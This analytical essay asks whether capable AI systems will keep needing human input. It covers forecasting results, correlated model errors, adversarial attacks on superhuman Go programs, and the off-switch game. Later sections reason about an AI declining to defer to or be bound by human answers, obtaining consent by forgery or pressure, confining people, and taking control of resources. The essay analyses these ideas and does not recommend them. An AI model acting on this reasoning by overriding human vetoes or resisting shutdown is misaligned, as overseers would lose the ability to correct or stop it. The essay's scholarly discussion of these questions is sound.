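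Regulators have already had to consider an AI that checks for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reader. Sánchez describes a trial of the system in 900 people with diabetes. It detected 87.2 per cent of those with the eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it, which met the targets agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration. Breast screening could move the same way in stages, with one human reader instead of two for most women, then none for those at lowest risk.

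Dividing cases by risk score has a weakness that joint judgement lacks. If the AI wrongly gives a mammogram a low risk score, fewer people read it. Occasional second readings of randomly chosen low-risk images would show how often this happens and whether human readers still find cancers that the AI misses. These checks would require far fewer readings than radiologists do now.

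## Human and AI forecasters

Forecasting can show how much people's answers add to an AI's without also testing how well people judge when to overrule the AI. If two forecasters disagree about the chance that a party will win an election, someone can average their estimates. That isn't possible when a doctor and an AI disagree about a diagnosis, because one of them has to give way.

Forecasting has other advantages as a test. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due, so an AI can't have memorised them, and the forecasts can be scored against later events without a grader. The questions are also about the outside world, where people may know things that an AI doesn't, which is almost never the case in chess.

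These advantages disappear if the AI can find out the answer. Researchers often test AI on past events, using date filters to hide later web pages. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) checked these filters in *ForecastGym* by repeating searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known. With one search service, the filtered results practically revealed the outcome for 92 per cent of the questions. Tests on events that have not yet happened deserve more trust.

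### The gap has nearly closed

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments that set ten professional forecasters against ten bots, AI systems that forecast automatically. It picks the bots that did best on a separate set of questions and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. A typical question asks how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

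The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals gave 60 per cent to something that happened, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 49 per cent.

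The bots averaged −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and showed no clear improvement over the following year. In the second quarter of 2025 they averaged −20.03, and Metaculus found that the professionals' lead was very unlikely to be due to chance. By spring 2026, Metaculus put the bots' average at −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that it reached −0.26 in the summer. In the earlier example, the bots would now give the event a 59.8 per cent chance, compared with the professionals' 60 per cent.

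Neither of the 2026 leads was statistically significant. The teams may still have differed in skill, since the spring result is compatible with anything from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. The best individual forecasters were still human. Professionals took the top four places in the summer and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. The bot team's score also depends on which bots are included, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

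AI has done even better in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest in which people and bots compete individually on about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans came first and second in the spring of 2026, and an AI from the company Preseen came third. In the next Cup, which ended in September, AI systems took the top two places. No AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). With so few questions, luck matters a lot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, nonetheless compares such contests to exhibition matches.

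ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices, which suit AI because answering them largely means looking up figures and past frequencies. The rest come from forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on those as well, which no AI had done before.

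The human baseline in that comparison is weak. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and on different questions from the newest systems, so the Institute has to adjust the scores for question difficulty. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

Parity may also be limited to ordinary questions about whether something will happen. Decision-makers often want to know what will happen *if* they do one thing or another. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought AI still trailed the top superforecasters on them, but they had no recent measurements.

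### Does adding people improve the AI's forecast?

When an AI has just caught up with professional forecasters, combining its estimates with theirs could still be more accurate than relying on either alone. If two forecasters are equally accurate and their error correlation is 0.8, averaging their estimates reduces the average squared error by 10 per cent.

Metaculus could test this on the 99 questions that both teams answered in spring 2026, but its analysis gives no score for a mixed team. The published intervals imply that the two teams' forecasts have become more alike. The standard deviation of the bots' per-question score against the professionals fell from about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 to about 18 in spring 2026. The questions were different, which may explain some of the fall. But if the bots' estimates now mostly match the professionals', averaging them helps less.

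Averaging also can't correct a mistake that human and AI forecasters share. Alexander notes that the top forecasters of both kinds have underestimated the speed of AI progress year after year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year, and AI solved one in November.

Some of the best evidence on combining human and AI forecasts uses prediction market prices as the human forecast. Traders buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar implies a chance of about 36 per cent. Traders with better information can profit by trading on it, which moves the price, so the price combines what many people know. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of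 about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which pooled forecasts generally matched how often events happened but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

Researchers usually grade these forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

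In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents search the news and forecast independently. Another agent investigates their disagreements, and a final step moves the forecast further from 50 per cent, because language models' forecasts tend to be too cautious. Alur and colleagues then combined the system's forecasts with market prices, learning the best weights from the other questions in each set.

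Tao and colleagues made a similar comparison with four language models released in the summer of 2026. They saved search results for 150 questions while the questions were still open, and later gave the models those results with the market prices removed. The table shows the Brier scores from both projects. The ForecastGym row uses the average forecast of the four models and the better of two blends, which gave that average a weight of one-fifth.

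| Questions | AI alone | Market alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster, 76 market questions from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| AIA Forecaster, 1,610 harder market questions | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| ForecastGym, last forecast before each event | 0.219 | 0.176 | 0.179 |

On the ForecastBench questions, combining the AI's forecasts with the market price scored slightly worse than the AI alone. Alur and colleagues conclude that the market price added nothing, but the evidence for this is weak. With only 76 questions, the best weight on the market could have been anywhere from zero to 0.58. In a separate experiment on the same questions, letting the AI read the price improved its score from 0.085 to 0.075. If the forecasts in the table also came from a system that had seen the price, averaging them with the price would have counted the price twice.

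On the harder questions, which covered politics, economics and technology, combining the AI's forecasts with the market's was more accurate than using either alone. The best mixture gave the market about two-thirds of the weight, and its average squared error was about 16 per cent lower than the AI's alone. These were past events, so leaked answers could have affected the result, but in checks on ForecastBench, Alur and colleagues found that leaks made almost no difference.

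In ForecastGym, the market alone beat both blends of market and AI forecasts, so an AI that could see the price would have done best to drop its own estimate and adopt the price. When one of the models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, saw prices in a trading simulation, it gave too little weight to the better forecaster, as people also do. It moved its estimate only about halfway to the market price, which improved its score but left it behind the market.

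A tournament on business ventures had the opposite result. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked language models, 346 managers and three investors with business degrees to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79 per cent of pairs of projects in the right order, and the best human about 60 per cent. Neither pooling people's judgements nor combining people with models beat the best model.

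That is a demanding standard, because nobody could have known beforehand which model would come first. A mixture might still have been a better choice than a model picked in advance, and with only 30 projects, the best model probably came first partly by luck. But the gap between the best model and the people was large, and there was little sign that the managers' forecasts contained information the models' forecasts lacked.

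### Why the results differ

The human forecasters in the venture tournament were very different from those in the market tests. The managers in the tournament read the same project descriptions as the models and had no special knowledge of the projects. Pooling their answers could cancel out individual errors but couldn't supply facts that none of them had. A market can be accurate even if the average trader knows little, as long as some traders know a lot and bet accordingly.

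One ForecastGym question, for example, asked about an album's first-week sales. Every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 units, but the market put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99 per cent, and the album sold 61,000. Like the doctor who saw the patient walk in, some traders probably had information that the AI lacked, in this case sales tracking that the searches missed.

In the states where the models trailed the market badly, an AI judge attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading the evidence. This is only a rough estimate, because the judge was a language model that knew the outcomes. But it is consistent with the finding that changing the search service moved Gemini's score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst of the four models.

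Relative accuracy also matters, because in the weighting formula it determines how high the error correlation can be before the weaker side stops helping. On the harder AIA questions, the published scores imply an error correlation of about 0.8 between the AI and the market, and the AI's forecasts were worth combining with the market price if the correlation was below about 0.94. In ForecastGym, the implied correlation was about 0.9 and the threshold was about 0.90. That is why the AI's forecasts helped on the AIA questions and not in ForecastGym, though the gap between the correlation and the threshold in ForecastGym is small enough for chance to explain it.

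These studies don't show the human contribution shrinking with newer models. The AIA Forecaster dates from 2025, and the venture tournament used models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. ForecastGym is the most recent of the three, and the market did best there. That result probably reflects the set-up more than the trend, since the models had to work from search results that someone else had collected and couldn't look further. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model that Tao and colleagues added as a check, scored 0.208 on the same evidence, well behind the market's 0.176.

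A better test would combine market prices with the specialised systems that did so well in the 2026 tournaments, on questions that are still open. It should also include individual professionals. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks, whereas an AI can read a market price in seconds. An AI would therefore have reason to hire the professionals only if they improved the forecast by much more than the market does.

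### What AI forecasters already take from people

Even an AI that beats every human forecaster may depend on people for its evidence. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, raised this objection to the parity claim in *Not So Fast*. It argued that leading AI systems might be repackaging market prices, and pointed out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The argument deserves an answer even though the company has an obvious interest in making it.

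It is at least partly right on ForecastBench. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on the benchmark's market questions, most of which came with a recent market price. The benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always saying 50 per cent scores 50. Copying the price would have scored about 70.9.

Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts and found none that demonstrably beat the market price, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Like Cassi's system, the superforecasters had seen the prices, and one wrote that the market's 36 per cent was "about right". The comparison between people and AI is therefore reasonably fair in this respect, but neither side's score shows how well it could forecast without the market.

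Other tests withheld market prices from the AIA Forecaster. On the 76 ForecastBench questions, it scored 0.085, better than the market's 0.096. On 64 live markets that closed within days, with the main market sites blocked, it scored 0.100 and the market 0.111. The live sample is too small to establish a lead, and a news article can still mention the odds. But a system that only repeated market prices should have done much worse without them.

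AI forecasters have done poorly without access to recent news. On the same 64 markets, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.361 without search, worse than forecasting 50 per cent every time. None of the ForecastGym models beat a constant 50 per cent forecast without evidence either. A model's training stops at some date, so it has no information about later events unless it looks them up.

Out-of-date knowledge may not be the whole explanation, though. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for forecasts without web search and compared each model's forecasts with market prices on the date its training data ended. The models were still substantially less accurate than the market. They were told to think only briefly, so some could probably have done better with more time.

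AI forecasters therefore depend on people much more for facts than for forecasts. For example, people have to hold elections, count the votes and publish the results. De Neufville describes how Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The officials who wrote those documents probably didn't know that an AI was reading them, and although they supplied information it needed, they didn't advise it, judge its forecasts or hold a veto over them.

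An AI can likewise use everything a market price reveals about traders' beliefs without asking them anything. The price may also stop reflecting human opinion. De Neufville says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis, and traders have a strong incentive to do the same. If AI systems come to do most of the profitable trading, an AI that uses the market price will mainly be relying on other AIs' forecasts.

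## What humans could supply that an AI could not get more cheaply elsewhere

AI forecasters rely on people to count votes and publish results, but machines could eventually do both. An AI that needs only the information has reason to use whichever source takes fewer resources to use.

The resources an AI needs to get an answer from a person depend on whether it must also support that person. A hospital AI that asks a doctor a question uses a few minutes of the doctor's time, because the doctor would be alive and at work anyway. An AI that controlled the world's land and energy, and kept people only for their answers, would have to count everything those people consumed. Human input could therefore take fewer resources than any alternative for today's systems, but far too many to be worthwhile for that one.

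### Facts that nobody has recorded

If nobody wrote down that a patient's cough began before they started a new drug, and the chart fits either order of events, an AI can't work out which came first, however well it reasons. It would need more observations, such as a recording of the cough that a phone in the patient's pocket might have made.

Whether a sensor is worth installing depends on how often the question it answers comes up. If asking a patient costs $5 of staff time and a camera costs $2,000, the camera pays for itself after 400 patients. A camera is worth buying to track how patients walk, which matters every day, but not to find out whether one patient ate something odd at a wedding. People notice and remember many things that nobody thought to measure. Their advantage will probably last longest for facts that are rare, local and hard to anticipate, like the professor's broken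 leg. They will also keep an advantage on events that happened before anyone installed a sensor, though their memories fade and the events matter less each year.

Laboratory work shows how a machine might replace knowledge that people can't easily write down. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, judges that human scientists are still better at "tacit experimental understanding", the know-how people pick up by doing experiments. But an AI with a robotic laboratory can do experiments too. King describes Adam, a system that chose experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses about yeast genes, ran them with robots, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. A later system, Eve, used each round of drug tests to decide what to test next. An AI that learns by trial and error like this doesn't have to get the know-how from technicians. Such laboratories still work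 within a defined range of experiments, so technicians should remain useful outside that range for some time.

King also points out that nature doesn't try to deceive scientists. Patients sometimes deceive doctors, for example about how much they drink, so a blood test can be more reliable than the patient's own answer. Plans are harder to measure. Before an operation, no sensor in the theatre can detect that the surgeon intends to let a trainee do the stitching. But the rota or the surgeon's messages might reveal it, and a more capable AI would be better at spotting such clues.

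### Different mistakes

People might also remain useful because they make different mistakes from an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with the substitution objection, that a superintelligence could design a wider range of minds itself. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that such minds would use much less energy than people. The objection doesn't depend on today's AI systems being varied.

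Today's systems often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models share more errors. In one data set, two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to more than 99.8 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

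Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models would tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. A tempting wrong answer could also fool a human lawyer. The results are good evidence that adding models is a poor way to get independent opinions, but they don't show that people would do better.

Forecasting has a similar complication. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three models from different companies on 568 resolved questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Averaging equally accurate forecasters with that correlation can reduce error variance by at most 23 per cent, however many are included. Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But each error here is the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that surprises everyone counts as a shared error. The scores of the AIA Forecaster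 and the prediction markets imply an error correlation of about 0.8, although the AIA Forecaster is an AI and the markets combine the views of many traders. Spiro's figure therefore doesn't show that models resemble one another more than they resemble a good human forecast.

The models may have learned some of their biases from people. Spiro compared average errors across five subject areas and found that the models' pattern closely matched that of human forecasters before ChatGPT was released. Five areas are too few to be confident that the match is real, but if it is, people are less independent of AI than they seem.

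Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested how much variety among models improves their combined forecasts. They had five models forecast 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament, then scored every combination of five forecasts with at most three from any one model. The best combination had two forecasts from a model with extra training in forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but it helped the most because its forecasts were less like the others'. Excluding it lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always saying 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding the specially trained model lowered the score by about 0.6 points, and excluding either Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5 lowered it by less than 0.1.

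Aitchison and colleagues picked the best mixture using the same questions they scored it on, so luck may explain part of the gain. Still, the result supports the case for asking humans, because an adviser can add the most without being the most accurate. It also supports the substitution objection, because the adviser was another AI. The specially trained model is particularly relevant to that objection, since its developers got a useful second opinion by training an existing model further.

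Choosing a model from another developer may not be enough, however. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two checkers that accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims. If their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Researchers tested 15 models on five data sets, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict on each claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

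The formula also shows when even a much less accurate person is a better check than a second AI. If two AIs each accept 10 per cent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 4.2 per cent of false claims will get past both. If a person who accepts 30 per cent of false claims replaces one of the AIs, and the person's errors are uncorrelated with the remaining AI's, the figure falls to 3 per cent. But if that correlation is even 0.1, the figure is 4.4 per cent and the second AI is the better check. The calculation leaves out the true claims that the person would wrongly reject.

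### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Go programs show that a system can be much better than people on average and still make mistakes that an amateur would avoid. In Go, players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an AI trained to find weaknesses in KataGo, a leading program. The attacking AI won by exploiting KataGo's poor judgement of groups that form a ring, but otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

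People haven't caught up with KataGo in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but with a two-stone head start, according to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). In the deciding game, he also had five hours to think, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds.

The blind spot has been hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each one:

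- KataGo's developers added examples of the weakness to its training. A new attacker still won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched very deeply.
- The researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The last attacker won 42 per cent of games at the same depth, after using about a quarter as much computation as the defender.
- They built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a transformer. It lost 78 per cent of games to an attacker adapted to it.

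A human expert could repeat several of these attacks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training leaves programs vulnerable to them, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

Defenses have improved somewhat. The researchers found that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, so training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. They also suggest training against a population of different opponents, or letting a program keep learning while it is under attack. They mention another group's hybrid network, which was more robust than a standard one but still vulnerable. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator still lists circular groups among the program's difficulties.

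These results count against the substitution objection in one respect. Changing the network didn't remove the weakness, so AIs that differ in obvious ways can still misjudge the same positions. People, who learned Go differently, can judge those positions correctly. But an AI discovered the weakness, and a person learned to exploit it only later. An AI may therefore find its own blind spots better by training an attacker than by waiting for people to notice them.

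I think the substitution objection is probably right about a superintelligence with plenty of resources and time to experiment, but it is a much weaker reason to ignore people now. A system can't easily design an adviser to correct errors it hasn't detected, and people are an existing source of different judgements.

### Humans as objects of study

A curious AI might keep people around to study them, even if it did not want their advice. *AI Needs Us?* concedes that a rough model of humanity would be enough for routine predictions, but argues that an unexpected invention or cultural shift could make the model inaccurate. One commenter on *AI Needs Us?* adds that an AI might want to predict other AIs it could meet in space, and the civilisations that built them. Humanity is the only known example of such a civilisation.

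Records and simulations could replace much of this. The same commenter thinks an AI would need some real people to calibrate its simulations but could do without them afterwards. The poster doubts this, because humanity may be too complex to simulate perfectly without observing real people. The commenter answers that even if simulation is possible, the AI would need real people to check the results. The post also repeats the novelist Iain M. Banks's worry that sufficiently detailed simulated people would be alive, so switching off the simulation would kill them. This worry would restrain only an AI that already cared about such deaths.

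Greater capability could reduce the need for live subjects in another way. Much of what an AI could learn about people is useful because people affect what happens, so an AI that could remove or confine them would have less need to predict them. Studying people might still help it understand aliens, but a single civilisation is limited evidence about others, and each further year of watching it would probably add less.

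Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a related hope at Musk's company xAI, which they say plans to make an AI that cares maximally about truth and curiosity. They ask readers to imagine an AI that cares about symmetry instead. Such an AI might not protect humans, even though they have matching left and right sides and manufacture a lot of wheels, because it could rearrange the same atoms into far more symmetrical things. Even if its strange idea of symmetry favoured human bodies, it could clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies in as little space as possible.

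This argument is strong for an AI that wants as much as possible of something it can manufacture, including novelty or true statements in general, but weaker for one that wants answers about humanity itself. People are hard to replace for studying how human languages change, because no arrangement of wheels would show that. The AI would still need a reason to care about the answer, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it unlikely that a truth-seeking AI would settle on the kinds of truths that humans tend to express.

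The comparison with farm animals in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies even if people are irreplaceable. The book notes that farmers confine hens, have bred chickens with breasts so large that some can't walk, and decide which cattle mate. Companies are now trying to make meat without cows, and if they succeed, there will be many fewer cows.

The comparison is weaker if interfering with people would spoil the data, as *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* argues. The essay likens leaving humanity alone to protecting isolated Nicobar islanders from outside contact. A reply to the essay raises the possibility that people in servitude, or a more compliant engineered species, might produce more of the complexity the AI wants. Experiments are a further problem, because an AI studying how societies respond to famine could learn more by causing several famines than by waiting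 for one.

The commenter on *AI Needs Us?* who discussed calibrating simulations also suggests physical simulations, with real people on thousands of planets under artificial skies. They would be alive and might feel free, but the AI would control the conditions they lived in.

The farm comparison therefore defeats the reassuring version of the argument, in which curiosity leads an AI to let humanity flourish. A curious AI might still keep some people alive, especially if it couldn't tell which questions it would want to answer later. But it might decide that recordings and stored DNA were enough.

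### Asking people what they want

If an AI's goal depends on what people want, it needs information about their wishes. It could ask them or infer their wishes from what they do, but behaviour is often ambiguous. A patient who stops taking a drug may dislike the side effects, be unable to afford it, or keep forgetting. Each reason needs a different response, and asking the patient is a quick way to tell them apart.

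Patients' testimony can also be unreliable, because they may say what they think the doctor wants to hear or misjudge how they will feel after an operation. An AI with years of records about similar patients might predict a patient's satisfaction better than the patient can. As its predictions improve, it has less to learn from asking patients, just as it has less to learn from a doctor's diagnosis.

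People form some preferences only when they have to choose. A patient may have no view about a risky operation to report until a surgeon explains it. An AI could try to predict what the patient would decide after hearing the explanation. How well it could do this is an empirical question, which the general difficulty of predicting people doesn't settle.

Consent gives permission, which a report of a preference does not. A patient who says "I would rather have the operation" tells the surgeon what they prefer, while a patient who agrees to the operation also permits the surgeon to perform it. A prediction of the patient's preference can replace the patient's report of it, but it can't give the surgeon permission to operate.

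Suppose an AI predicts that each of 100 patients would agree to an operation, and it is right about 99 of them. If it operates without asking, one patient gets an operation they would have refused, and the other 99 get one they would have accepted but didn't consent to. Perfect accuracy would prevent the unwanted operation, but the patients still wouldn't have consented.

Doctors sometimes act on a prediction of what a patient would choose, as when an unconscious patient needs emergency surgery, because they can't ask. This doesn't permit them to skip the question when the patient is awake, however confident they are about the answer. A patient can also leave written instructions or appoint a relative to decide, but the authority of these arrangements comes from something the patient did.

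Consent, like people's other reasons for staying involved, influences an AI only if the AI values it or people can enforce it. If a pharmacy won't release a drug without the patient's signature, an AI that cares only about treatment has an instrumental reason to get the signature. But a signature that was forged, or obtained by misleading or pressuring the patient, would serve the AI equally well as long as the pharmacy accepted it. The AI would no longer have this reason if it gained control of the pharmacy.

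An AI that values consent for its own sake has a reason to ask for it, and that reason doesn't weaken as the AI's predictions improve. But this reason is final rather than instrumental, so it can't support the claim that AIs will consult people whatever goals the AIs have. An AI that wants to satisfy human wishes but is unsure what they are may have another reason to let people decide, but that reason also depends on what the AI wants.

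### Freedom, numbers and authority

Even if people were an irreplaceable source of information, that alone would not show that an AI must keep consulting them, leave them free and let them keep some authority.

An AI that relies on people for local facts needs to give them only enough freedom to remain informative. A neighbour who never leaves the house won't hear about the professor's accident, so the AI has some reason to let people move about and talk to one another. It doesn't need to let them refuse to answer. Threats may lead people to lie, but the AI could check their answers against records or other people's answers, and reward accurate ones.

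The number of people needed depends on the question. A random sample of 10,000 is enough to estimate the share of humanity that holds some opinion to within about one percentage point. Asking all eight billion would be more precise, but few decisions depend on the extra precision. Learning local facts takes more people, because someone has to be in each place, but an AI has little use for a witness in a village if it doesn't care what happens there.

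Authority is the hardest of the three to justify by its usefulness. Knowledge that is hard to pass on, like a surgeon's feel for tissue, can justify giving people some control, but someone who supplies an ordinary fact can leave the decision to the AI. Requiring people's consent would give them a veto, since permission means little if they can't withhold it. But the AI's need for their knowledge, however great, doesn't give them that veto.

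## Why an AI unsure of human wishes would defer, and for how long

Uncertainty about what people want might give an AI a reason to accept a human veto. An AI that aims to satisfy a patient's wishes but isn't sure what they are may do better by letting the patient decide. In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building advanced AI on this principle. Such an AI would defer to people, letting them decide when it could act on its own estimate of their wishes. But as it learned more about people, it might have less reason to defer.

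### The off-switch game

The standard model comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. An AI is considering an action that is worth U to a human, where a negative U means that the human would be better off without it. The human knows U. The AI knows only how likely the different values are, and its sole aim is to get the best result for the human. It has three options:

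- act without asking, for a result of U
- switch itself off, for a result of 0
- defer, by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it (U) or switch the AI off (0)

For example, a hospital AI deciding whether to book a patient for an operation can book it, drop the idea, or leave the choice to the patient.

A perfectly rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring therefore gives U or 0, whichever is larger. That is at least as good as acting and at least as good as switching off, for every possible U, so it is also at least as good on average:

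E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

If the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than both alternatives, even if the AI is 99 per cent sure that the action would help. By deferring, the AI learns from the human's choice whether U is positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the reasoning is the same as in the theorem that free information never hurts an ideal reasoner.

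The result holds only if the human's choice depends on U. If the human pressed the switch at random, deferring would produce a mixture of U and 0, which can't be better than whichever of the two the AI prefers.

### How reliable the human has to be

Suppose the AI's belief about U follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 1. The AI expects the operation to help, so without the patient's answer it would book it and score 1 on average. The gain from deferring to a perfect judge is

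E[max(U, 0)] − E[U] = E[max(−U, 0)]

which is the average harm that the human prevents. For a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, this equals σφ(1/σ) − Φ(−1/σ), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. If σ is 2, the gain is 2 × 0.352 − 0.309, or about 0.40.

Now suppose the human gives the wrong verdict at a fixed rate e, whatever U is. The human then fails to prevent a share e of the harm and also blocks a share e of the benefit. Together these mistakes lower the average result by e × E|U|, where E|U| is the average size of U ignoring its sign. Deferring pays only if

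e < E[max(−U, 0)] / E|U|

When U has a mean of 1, E|U| is 1 plus twice the gain from a perfect judge. If σ is 2, the gain is 0.396 and E|U| is 1.791, so the limit is 0.396 / 1.791, or about 22 per cent.

| AI's uncertainty (σ) | Chance that acting does harm | Gain from deferring to a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 22.1% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 7.1% |
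| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | 0.42% |

When the AI's uncertainty falls to a quarter of its original level, the gain from deferring falls by a factor of more than 90. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time, like the doctor in the earlier examples, is worth deferring to only in the first row.

In the last row, the AI should not defer even to a patient who is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, although acting without asking would do harm 2.3 per cent of the time. This is because the AI's mistakes are smaller than the patient's. The patient loses 0.19 on average from a harmful operation, but 1.03 from wrongly refusing a helpful one.

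A fixed error rate underrates human judgement, because people make more mistakes in close cases, where mistakes matter less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also model a human whose chance of error falls as the stakes rise. If the human judges U with a normally distributed error and σ is 1, deferring is the AI's better choice until the human is wrong about 16 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent under a fixed error rate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

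More realistic errors raise the limit, but it still falls to zero as the AI becomes certain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds this. Refusing to defer is sometimes plainly right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

The model also assumes no loss from asking. If that loss is more than 0.0042, the AI in the last row shouldn't defer even to someone who never makes a mistake.

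### Obedience while the AI learns

The off-switch game has only one decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an AI that receives a series of orders and learns more about what the human wants from each one. The human knows what they want but doesn't always give the best order for getting it. If the AI's model of the human is correct, acting on its best estimate of the human's preferences does at least as well on average as obeying, and better if the human isn't perfectly rational.

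In simulations with ten possible actions in each round, the AI obeyed less as it learned, until it followed an order only when the ordered action was the best one. By then, it would have done the same things without orders. Less rational humans gave noisier evidence about their preferences, so the AI took longer to learn from them, but it eventually gained more by disobeying them.

This supports deference while the AI is learning, and how long that takes depends on how informative people's orders are. It also shows a drawback of permanent obedience, since an obedient AI can never do better than the orders it receives. Milli and colleagues conclude that AI should eventually decide for itself when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience until they can trust its model of people.

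### Listening without deferring

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) separates learning what someone wants from letting them decide. In one example, an assistant called Rob could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always reflects her preferences, deferring is worth 40.5, because she approves 90 per cent of the time and the booking is then worth 45 on average.

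But Rob might mishear Alice, or she might lie or deceive herself about what she wants. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking. For any error rate above zero, Rob should stop deferring once he is confident enough.

The theorem about free information still holds in this example, because it applies to someone who can ignore an answer after hearing it, and deferring removes that freedom. If Alice's answers are misleading 2 per cent of the time, deferring is worth about 39.7, while listening and then deciding is worth 40, because Rob books the hotel whatever she says. An AI can therefore have good reason not to let people's answers bind it, even if it has no objection to hearing them.

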